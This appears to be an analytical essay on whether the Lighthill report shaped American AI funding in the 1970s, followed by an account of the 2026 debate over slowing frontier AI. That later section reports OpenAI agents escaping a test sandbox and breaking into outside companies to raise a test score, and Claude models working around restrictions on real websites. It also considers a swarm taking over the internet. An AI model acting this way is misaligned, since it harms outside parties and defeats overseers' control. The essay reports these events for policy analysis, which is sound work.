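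Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later military computing programme, describe the amendment as a ban on basic research, but its wording allowed basic research with a clear military use. They report that Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but by then the Defense Department had changed its policies to comply, and it never changed them back. Roberts later recalled that the amendment forced him to produce far more paperwork and to add development work so that he could defend the overall programme. His office also emphasised possible impact over theory in its submissions on AI.

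Some of the compliance with the amendment was only on paper. Feigenbaum told Aspray that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the armed forces and that the military justifications they wrote were silly. ARPA's staff agreed and began writing the justifications themselves, attaching them to the proposals without showing the researchers. Students later obtained these documents under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with the military purpose they gave for his work, which he had never heard of. Feigenbaum nevertheless called the amendment "the end of Eden", because it started a bureaucracy that made ARPA steadily slower and harder to deal with.

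The amendment also affected sciences that Lighthill had never reviewed. Many university physics groups lost their military contracts and had to look for civilian money, which took time to arrive. Hill describes a very tight market for university posts in 1973 and 1974, when Bardeen was looking for one. AI researchers who struggled to find money in those years may have been affected by the same wider shortage.

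Haigh dates the law to 1973 and says it coincided with the SRC's publication of the Lighthill report that year. The law actually passed in 1969, which helps his case, since it can't have been a response to a report that Lighthill had not yet written. American officials were therefore asking for relevance more than three years before they could have read him in print.

Feigenbaum recalled that around 1970 or 1971 ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, asked what AI had done for him lately. The researchers wrote a long defence of work ranging from cognitive science to computer vision. Feigenbaum thought Lukasik was persuaded by DENDRAL, a program that could match specialists on a hard problem in chemistry. At a meeting Feigenbaum dated to 1972, Lukasik drew a curve that fell to zero after five years for an ordinary ARPA project, and a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment.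 Feigenbaum admitted that his account was very Stanford-centred. If he was right about the outcome, ARPA examined AI at about the same time as the SRC did and decided to keep funding it.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

ARPA was expanding one kind of work that Lighthill considered a waste of money. In 1971 Roberts started Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build computers that could follow continuous speech. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, said that making a computer understand human speech was impossible, according to Roberts. Roberts still committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow them with another five-year project.

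He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon and J. C. R. Licklider, the founding head of ARPA's computing office, recommended an easier target of 1,000 words on one restricted subject, with only a few speakers and little background noise. The main project groups were Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, the System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

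Five years later Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. Nobody tested a fourth, built jointly by SRI and the System Development Corporation. The National Research Council judged that HARPY, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But ARPA and its contractors had not agreed at the start exactly how to test performance, and the argument over the tests split both the agency and the researchers. Some of ARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. ARPA, by then called DARPA, ended the programme without funding the second five years, although IBM and other companies continued speech research.

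This was a real loss to the field, and it came after the Lighthill report, but its causes were particular to the programme. Roberts had made an unusually specific promise with a deadline, and DARPA's managers could argue without Lighthill's help that the researchers had missed it. Roberts had also started the programme against the advice of a national academy, which counts against the view that expert reviews decide what funders do.

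### The American Study Group and George Heilmeier

The best evidence that Lighthill influenced American funding is the National Research Council's account of a panel called the American Study Group. According to the council, his report raised questions about AI funding in the United States and led the Defense Department to set up the panel to assess DARPA's AI programme. Its members included some of the leading AI researchers, but they raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Their work informed George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA who was then an assistant director of defence research and later ran DARPA. The Lighthill report and the panel, according to the council, led DARPA to move money out of robotics and to shift from undirected research to work for military missions.

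The National Research Council took this last claim from James Fleck's 1982 study of the field, but included in a note a dissenting view from Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later headed DARPA's computing office. Amarel said in 1988 that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". He may not have known everything that happened inside the Pentagon in 1973, but he was well placed to hear about it. Skinner names him among those who prepared the next assessment of AI for DARPA, in the summer of 1975.

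After becoming DARPA's director that year, Heilmeier ordered that assessment from the Jasons, a group of eminent university scientists who spent their summers advising the Pentagon. Skinner calls them a packed jury because they consulted Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Feigenbaum and others. The Jasons found that AI was a worthwhile field. This apparently reassured Heilmeier, but he did not relax his demands, so the favourable review did not protect undirected research.

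According to Roland and Shiman, Heilmeier asked of every proposal what the limits of current practice were, what state the technology was in, what was new in the idea, how he could measure success, what the milestones were and how he would know that the researchers were making progress. Few managers would find these questions unreasonable, but they shocked people who had been used to receiving money on the strength of a telephone call. Heilmeier remembered a deputation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get the money to good people and ask no questions, and he complained that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

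He cut basic AI research and pushed the field towards applications. He favoured projects such as a simulated naval command centre that could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. He also offered researchers problems such as reading Morse code and interpreting sonar signals, and told them he could justify more fundamental work if they took these on. Feigenbaum agreed, and with his colleague Penny Nii he built a system that combined data from different naval sensors to track Soviet submarines. The work led them to a new way of organising programs, in which separate sources of knowledge share a common store of results.

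Roland and Shiman attribute Heilmeier's approach to the political climate in Washington after Vietnam and Watergate, when Congress wanted research to produce a direct military return. They don't cite Lighthill as an influence. Heilmeier had worked in the Pentagon's research directorate since 1971, so he had time to absorb this attitude before the Lighthill report was published, whether or not he read it later.

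SRI was among the places that lost most. Its best-known project was Shakey, a wheeled robot that navigated with a television camera and could plan how to carry out simple instructions. Nils Nilsson, who worked on it, remembered military officials feeling that robots were both too far in the future and a little too frightening to support, and he noticed the contradiction. The officials wanted SRI to help commanders make decisions instead. When the money for Shakey stopped, Nilsson's group used some of its software in a system to guide a technician through repairs. DARPA then wanted that project to focus more on military command too, and Nilsson resigned as its head.

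SRI's Shakey robot project is usually dated from 1966 to 1972. If those dates are right, the project ended before the SRC published the Lighthill report, and the report could have influenced only the later shift away from robotics. Skinner, however, puts the end of Shakey's funding in 1974 or 1975, late enough for the report to have had some influence.

### What the budgets show

Skinner has collected yearly figures for ARPA's computing research from congressional hearings. Four budget lines cover most of what researchers would have called AI: "intelligent systems", speech understanding, picture processing and automatic programming (getting computers to write programs). The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The 1974 and 1975 amounts are advance estimates that officials gave Congress, so they may differ from what ARPA spent.

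| Fiscal year | Intelligent systems | Speech | Picture processing | Automatic programming | Total of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 1972 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| 1973 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1974 (estimate) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| 1975 (estimate) | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |

The jump from 1971 to 1972 is misleading because in 1971 ARPA put half of its spending on computing research, $8.0 million, under "completed projects", and some of that was probably AI. From 1972 on, the table gives a fair idea of what officials planned. The total of the four lines fell by about 11 per cent in two years and then recovered to its 1972 level of $14.3 million. But prices rose by about a quarter between fiscal 1972 and fiscal 1975, so the same sum bought about a fifth less.

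The "intelligent systems" line fell much further, by 41 per cent between 1972 and 1974. Researchers who depended on it could truthfully say that their funding had collapsed, although those working on speech saw no cut. American fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1973 was mostly over when the SRC published the Lighthill report, and the line had already lost a quarter of its money. Lighthill can hardly have caused that part of the fall, unless ARPA's managers read the private version of his report remarkably early and were persuaded at once.

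DARPA later changed its categories, which makes the Heilmeier years harder to judge. In fiscal 1976 it spent $8.0 million on intelligent systems and $3.3 million on image understanding, and no longer listed speech or automatic programming separately. If those two lines covered all its AI work, AI spending fell from $14.3 million in 1972 to $11.3 million in 1976, a drop of about 40 per cent after inflation. If DARPA was funding speech from another part of its budget in 1976, a fair comparison also excludes speech from the 1972 figure, and the drop is closer to a fifth, which is still substantial.

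Most of these figures cover only what the Pentagon called research and leave out "exploratory development", the more applied category into which Heilmeier and his predecessors moved much of the AI work. Roland and Shiman, drawing on an earlier history of the computing office by Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, report that basic research received about 60 per cent of the office's money at the start of the 1970s and 42 per cent in the budget for fiscal 1980. If the total had stayed the same, that shift alone would have cut the money for basic research by 30 per cent. The office's total did not grow under Heilmeier to make up for it, and DARPA's director told Congress in 1981 that the agency's whole budget had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976 after inflation.

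Skinner writes that researchers got "not less money, but rather slower money", because DARPA replaced multi-year projects with yearly ones and reviewed them regularly. Her figures suggest that they also got less money, at least for undirected work. She also reports that DARPA's total spending was about $400 million a year from 1975 to 1977, double the 1973 figure, which doesn't fit the director's testimony that it was falling after adjustment for inflation. The two totals probably cover different things, and the individual lines she copied from the hearings are more reliable.

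### Which accounts of 1974 conflict

DARPA seems unlikely to have cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech contract at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Popular accounts of a sharp cutback that year often repeat this claim, citing Crevier's 1993 history. According to the National Research Council, $3 million was the annual budget of the whole speech programme, which DARPA divided among five main groups and several smaller ones, and the programme ran its full five years from 1971. The estimate DARPA gave Congress for fiscal 1975 also includes $3.5 million for speech, though DARPA could have cut the programme short afterwards. Skinner gives a third version, in which DARPA stopped the money in 1975 under Heilmeier. The popular story may combine the real loss of the second five years with a date that people already associated with the AI winter.

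Fleck and Amarel also disagree outright, since the Lighthill report can't have both redirected American money and had no effect on the country. But many of the other accounts are compatible, and three of them could be right about the same year because they describe different things. The National Research Council said that total funding to three universities hardly diminished. Nilsson described one project at a fourth institution, where DARPA was "the only game in town". Roland and Shiman described the balance between basic and applied work.

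Feigenbaum's experience was nearly the opposite of Nilsson's. Licklider returned to run the computing office at the start of 1974, and Feigenbaum told Aspray that during this second term Licklider called his budget request ridiculously small and told him to double it. He did, and the project grew. His AI group at Stanford may therefore have been getting twice as much from DARPA as before in what was supposedly the worst year of the winter. Feigenbaum called the Heilmeier years "rough" but remembered small budget cuts at most, though he was speaking fifteen years later and warned that details had faded. His funding was also unusually secure, because his work had obvious uses and the National Institutes of Health supported it even more generously than DARPA did.

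McCarthy, who like Feigenbaum was at Stanford, thought that ARPA's doctrines had changed much more than the work it supported. From about 1970, he recalled, officials increasingly asked what researchers would do for them in the next two years, but went on supporting much the same people. At MIT, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert disliked writing detailed proposals so much that they gave up running the AI laboratory in 1972. Patrick Winston, who succeeded them, learned to explain how a study of reasoning might apply to ship maintenance. These men had lost a good deal of freedom, which doesn't show up in budget figures, and some had lost it before the Lighthill report appeared.

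The growth of the field that Haigh describes partly explains the old laboratories' hard times, and it would have made the loss feel worse. If the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978 while the money stayed about level, the average amount per person fell to a little more than a third of what it had been. DARPA never divided its money equally, but Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, complained to an interviewer that hundreds of universities and contractors had come to compete for small pieces of the funding that MIT used to get quickly.

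### How much of the change to credit to Lighthill

Lighthill probably had little to do with the American change as a whole. Before anyone in the United States could have read the published report, Roberts had put AI on a formal footing, Congress had demanded military relevance and Lukasik had asked for results. The main budget line for AI was already falling. The speech programme ended because of a dispute about its tests. Heilmeier's demands followed from what Congress wanted of the Defense Department, and he applied them to every proposal he received, in any field.

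Lighthill may still have influenced two American developments, the creation of the American Study Group and the move away from robotics. If the National Research Council is right about why the Defense Department set up the panel, he prompted an official review in another country, which few such surveys do. His report may also have made robotics easier to cut, because it singled out the field and gave officials a respectable scientific argument against it. The evidence for this is one scholar's judgement, which a well-informed participant rejected, and SRI may have lost Shakey too early for the report to matter. The panel's papers, or letters showing why the Defense Department convened it, could strengthen the case.

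Without the Lighthill report, DARPA would very probably still have moved its AI money towards military uses in the mid-1970s, because Congress had already told it to change course. Robotics might have kept more of its support for a year or two, though Nilsson's account suggests that officials had their own doubts about it. The report probably had a larger effect in Britain, where the SRC had commissioned it and went on to use its categories.

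## Two views on whether a safety review could slow frontier AI today

Lighthill told a public funder that one kind of AI research was not worth its cost. The people who now want to slow frontier AI have nearly the opposite complaint, that the research is succeeding faster than anyone can learn to control the results. Many of them work for the companies doing the research. They think a credible finding of danger could lead governments and companies to slow down, and some want a law that would let a government order a slowdown based on such a finding. Their opponents think a review would make little difference to a race between companies and countries, or that a slowdown would do more harm than good.

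### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

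No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk launched his own AI company in July. In November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI that did not commit any of them to a halt.

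The signers had argued from the overall direction of the technology, not from a finding that a particular system was too dangerous to continue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants a slowdown but still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. He asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive much, so studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its makers intend) would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Amodei has an interest in this view, since Anthropic had released its first Claude model a week before the letter. But it is fair to ask his question about any proposed delay.

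### The employees' letter and the September calls

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could soon begin. In this process, developers use AI models to build better models, which help build the next ones, possibly faster than people can check the results. The company planned to spend the next few months asking governments, researchers and rival firms whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

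On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped from a locked test environment. They had reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In mid-August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was still holding back frontier training and moving resources to safety.

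A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including some senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories.

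The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This suggests they thought nobody had the means in July 2026. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants far more caution than the companies do, quotes that statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He supported the letter because he thought that, without groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse methods.

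The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Berkowitz (2026) tracked the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed soon after noon. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work.

Amodei wanted a slowdown now for two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he was alarmed by OpenAI's escaped agents, which had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars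 of damage. He hoped a slowdown would gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Developers could use that time to work on alignment, because current models, unlike those of 2023, behave badly in ways that researchers can study.

The escape seems to have influenced these executives more than three years of general argument had, though they may have had other motives too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, lawmakers had noticed that voters liked the idea of a crackdown, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set.

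### Amodei's proposed law

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel outlining what Congress should pass. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that at the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not specify what evidence would change its mind.

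Under his plan, a company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the result close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run without showing that a disaster was imminent.

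Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had built a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. AI companies have used their models for years to write routine code and optimize the calculations their chips run, so a ban on all such help would be hard to define. A waiting period would be much easier to define, although someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

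Finally, an agency would hold back models that reached set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they slow companies down and also reward them for making models safer.

Such a law would give a safety review much more force than Lighthill's report had. The SRC could act on his advice only by withholding its own funding, while an agency with the powers Amodei describes could stop work that a company was funding itself.

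On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before they crossed the next limit. But Altman and Brockman propose no waiting period and no government role in enforcing the limits, as Parekh notes. Earlier in November, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). That standard is demanding because a weak case for safety would be enough to defer training, even if a reviewer found no danger.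 But with nobody to enforce it, each company would judge its own case.

### Companies that have restricted themselves

Anthropic has already restricted some of its own work after a review. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

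The case supports the first view in one respect, because Anthropic accepted an inconvenient restriction after finding a problem that had done little harm. But it is poor evidence that a review can slow development. Anthropic changed how it tests models, which need not delay training. It also did the review itself, chose the restriction, and can decide when to lift it.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes OpenAI's second training pause in three months, presumably the one that the company has since dated to September. OpenAI must have resumed training between the two pauses, so the first lasted less than three months.

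Anthropic announced larger steps with Amodei's second essay, in which he wrote that no safety incident had prompted the main one. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving from capability work to safety and security, joining dozens who moved earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones.

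An outside review may have contributed to the 14-day wait. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The timing is consistent with the finding leading to a slowdown but doesn't prove that it did, because Amodei had been calling for one since September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he recommends for everyone, and links the gap to pressure from investors and the race to keep up. Constantin adds that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model only a day before Anthropic announced its restraint.

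### A longer slowdown or a full halt

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks these steps are far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's estimates of how much they would delay two milestones. The first is AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and the second is AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Making every improved model from January 2027 wait 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting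 model slightly underestimates that effect.

These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they come from a model of a process that nobody has observed. They still suggest that waiting periods have a weakness. In the estimates, a wait imposed on every new model delays the first milestone by only about the length of one wait. This makes sense if the rule leaves researchers with tools that are two or three months out of date but never stops their work.

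Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince the Chinese government that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Otherwise, he would aim to hold back the most dangerous systems until developers knew with high confidence how to build them safely.

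His pause could therefore begin without a new finding of danger. He supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks disputes over when to use it are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which an agency could apply without proving that a particular model was dangerous.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is also unconvinced by Amodei's confidence. He says Amodei has to believe that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set an example. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that the strategy pushes other companies to race faster as well as to adopt better safety practices.

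Some people inside the companies and in Congress want to stop frontier AI development outright. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has declared a national emergency over AI and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Unlike a pause, a ban has no built-in end, so its supporters do not need to specify what evidence would allow work to restart.

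### China and the race between companies

Many opponents of a slowdown cite China first. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, was among the Silicon Valley figures who answered the September calls by arguing that a slowdown would only let adversaries without such qualms catch up. On this view, even a correct safety review could be a bad reason to hold back an American model, because a less careful government might soon have one just as capable.

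Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Beyond that point, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He wants to protect the lead with export controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. Lifland accepts the limit too, which is why he wants a negotiated deal. The three men have very different policies, and Amodei, unlike Sacks, would give up some of the lead for the sake of caution. But none of them thinks the United States can safely slow down alone indefinitely.

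The American and Chinese governments have some contact, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, and Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared the American companies' second thoughts.

The American companies face a similar problem with one another. Axios described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. If that is right, a company could fully believe a safety finding and still not act on it alone. According to the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, nobody seems willing to slow the race. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay make that an overstatement, but both companies chose steps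 small enough to keep them in the race.

### Regulatory capture and distrust of the companies

Sacks also doubts the companies' motives. On the night of the September calls, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the calls had been an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* on the conservative site Townhall, backed the dare, arguing that nobody needs Washington's permission to slow down.

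Anthropic has since slowed down a little, which counts against the simplest form of the charge. The dare also does not show that a law is unnecessary. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone, and Amodei argues that legislation is needed because only a law can make every company comply.

Sacks made a more specific objection to Amodei's second essay, arguing that testing, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which a big company with one family of models can absorb. He thinks the same rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This is a serious point about competition, but how much it matters depends on who has to comply. Amodei wrote his proposals for frontier companies, and a law that exempted small custom models would avoid much of the cost Sacks describes. The exemption could also leave out models that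 safety advocates worry about. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long been concerned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

People who want strong regulation can also distrust the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the current race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and he thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

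Other critics doubt the finding itself. After Anthropic's warning in June, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that all the big companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern, and thought that AI writing more of a company's code showed only that the technology was helpful. Since then, OpenAI has disclosed the July escape, and METR has found that AI help nearly doubled the speed of improvement at Anthropic. Both weaken the claim that the companies had nothing to worry about, though neither shows that AI is about to escape human control.

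Distrust of AI leaders may matter more in Washington than doubts about the evidence. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers were losing patience with these leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. Much of the public shares this distrust but still wants safety rules. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74 per cent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 per cent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

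Some opponents object to heavy regulation no matter who proposes it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) wants light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. He also points out that any stricter bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

### Present harms

Another group of critics thinks that arguments about AI escaping control or ending human life draw attention away from harm that companies are already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known statement of this view in their reply to the 2023 pause letter, which had cited their earlier paper on the dangers of large language models. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data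 without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

Some of the rules these critics favour might slow development, and they are not defending its pace. But they would expect a review of catastrophic risk to address the wrong question, and to flatter the companies by treating their products as more powerful than they are. The strength of this objection depends on whether lawmakers can attend to both kinds of harm. Newsweek describes bills in congressional committees on subjects from copyright to "kill switches" for AI systems, and lawmakers working on both children's safety and superintelligence. Congress can evidently discuss all of these subjects at once, although it may lack the time or votes to pass laws on all of them.

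### Lighthill's absence from the dispute

Hardly anyone in this dispute seems to use Lighthill or the AI winters as a precedent. Amodei models outside evaluators on bank supervision, and when he looks back at earlier attempts to slow AI, he discusses the 2023 letter. Sacks bases his argument on competition with China and the costs of regulation, and Lifland bases his on a model of future progress.

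The Lighthill Report is an awkward precedent for both sides. People who want a slowdown would have to explain why a report that called AI research disappointing should encourage anyone who finds it dangerously successful. Their opponents could cite the 1973 report as a warning about experts who underestimate a field, but Lighthill's mistake, if he made one, was to expect too little of AI, whereas Amodei's critics accuse him of expecting too much. Giansiracusa, who thinks AI researchers exaggerate what their results mean, is closer to Lighthill than anyone calling for a slowdown is. Scepticism like his, which gave a funder a reason to stop paying for AI research in the 1970s, now gives people a reason not to worry about AI.

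### Where the two views part

Sacks assumes in his dare that companies control their own spending and can slow down whenever they choose. Amodei thinks competition prevents them from slowing down enough, and he wants a government that can make them all slow down. The SRC did not need such power over British robot builders because it paid for most of their work. A review of frontier AI could have an effect like the Lighthill Report's only if it persuaded the companies' current funders or someone with the power to stop the companies.

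They also differ over what kind of finding would be enough. Altman's standard would require developers to show that a model is safe, while most of Sacks's objections would still apply even after a convincing finding that the model is unsafe. OpenAI responded to the July escape within days, while the general arguments of 2023 got almost no response. But an agency that waits for incidents may act too late, and one that acts on forecasts will have to defend disputed judgements about harm that has not happened.

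It matters who conducts the review because the people with the best access to frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Karpf would discount their warnings for that reason, and Sacks suspects them of using safety to keep out competitors. Amodei hopes that evaluators from organisations such as METR can judge the models independently. Until a law gives these evaluators a right of access, however, they need each company's permission to evaluate its models.

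Finally, they disagree about what happens to the work when one developer stops. Sacks expects rivals in China to carry on and benefit. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead if the slowdown is shorter than its lead, and Lifland would use a treaty to try to stop rivals from continuing. If Sacks is right, even a correct and widely believed finding of danger might change only who builds the next model.

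## Who pays for AI research and who can order it to stop

In 1973 the Science Research Council could act on Lighthill's verdict without a new law because it had commissioned the review and paid for most of the research it covered. Its grants were for fixed terms, so funding ended when a grant expired unless a committee approved a new application.

A company that pays for its own research continues until someone with the authority to stop it does so. Work on a frontier model therefore goes on while a government is undecided about it. To slow that work, a reviewer today would have to persuade either the people who pay for it or an official with stop power, meaning legal authority to halt a model's training, internal use or release no matter who is paying.

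### What a research council could withdraw

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's closest current equivalent to the SRC. It contains seven research councils, and the head of the council that inherited much of the SRC's work also leads UKRI's AI programme. In its first AI strategy, published in February 2026, UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, more than to any other single area. That averages £400 million a year, or about $520 million at $1.30 to the pound.

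Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in as much in three days as UKRI plans to spend on AI in a year.

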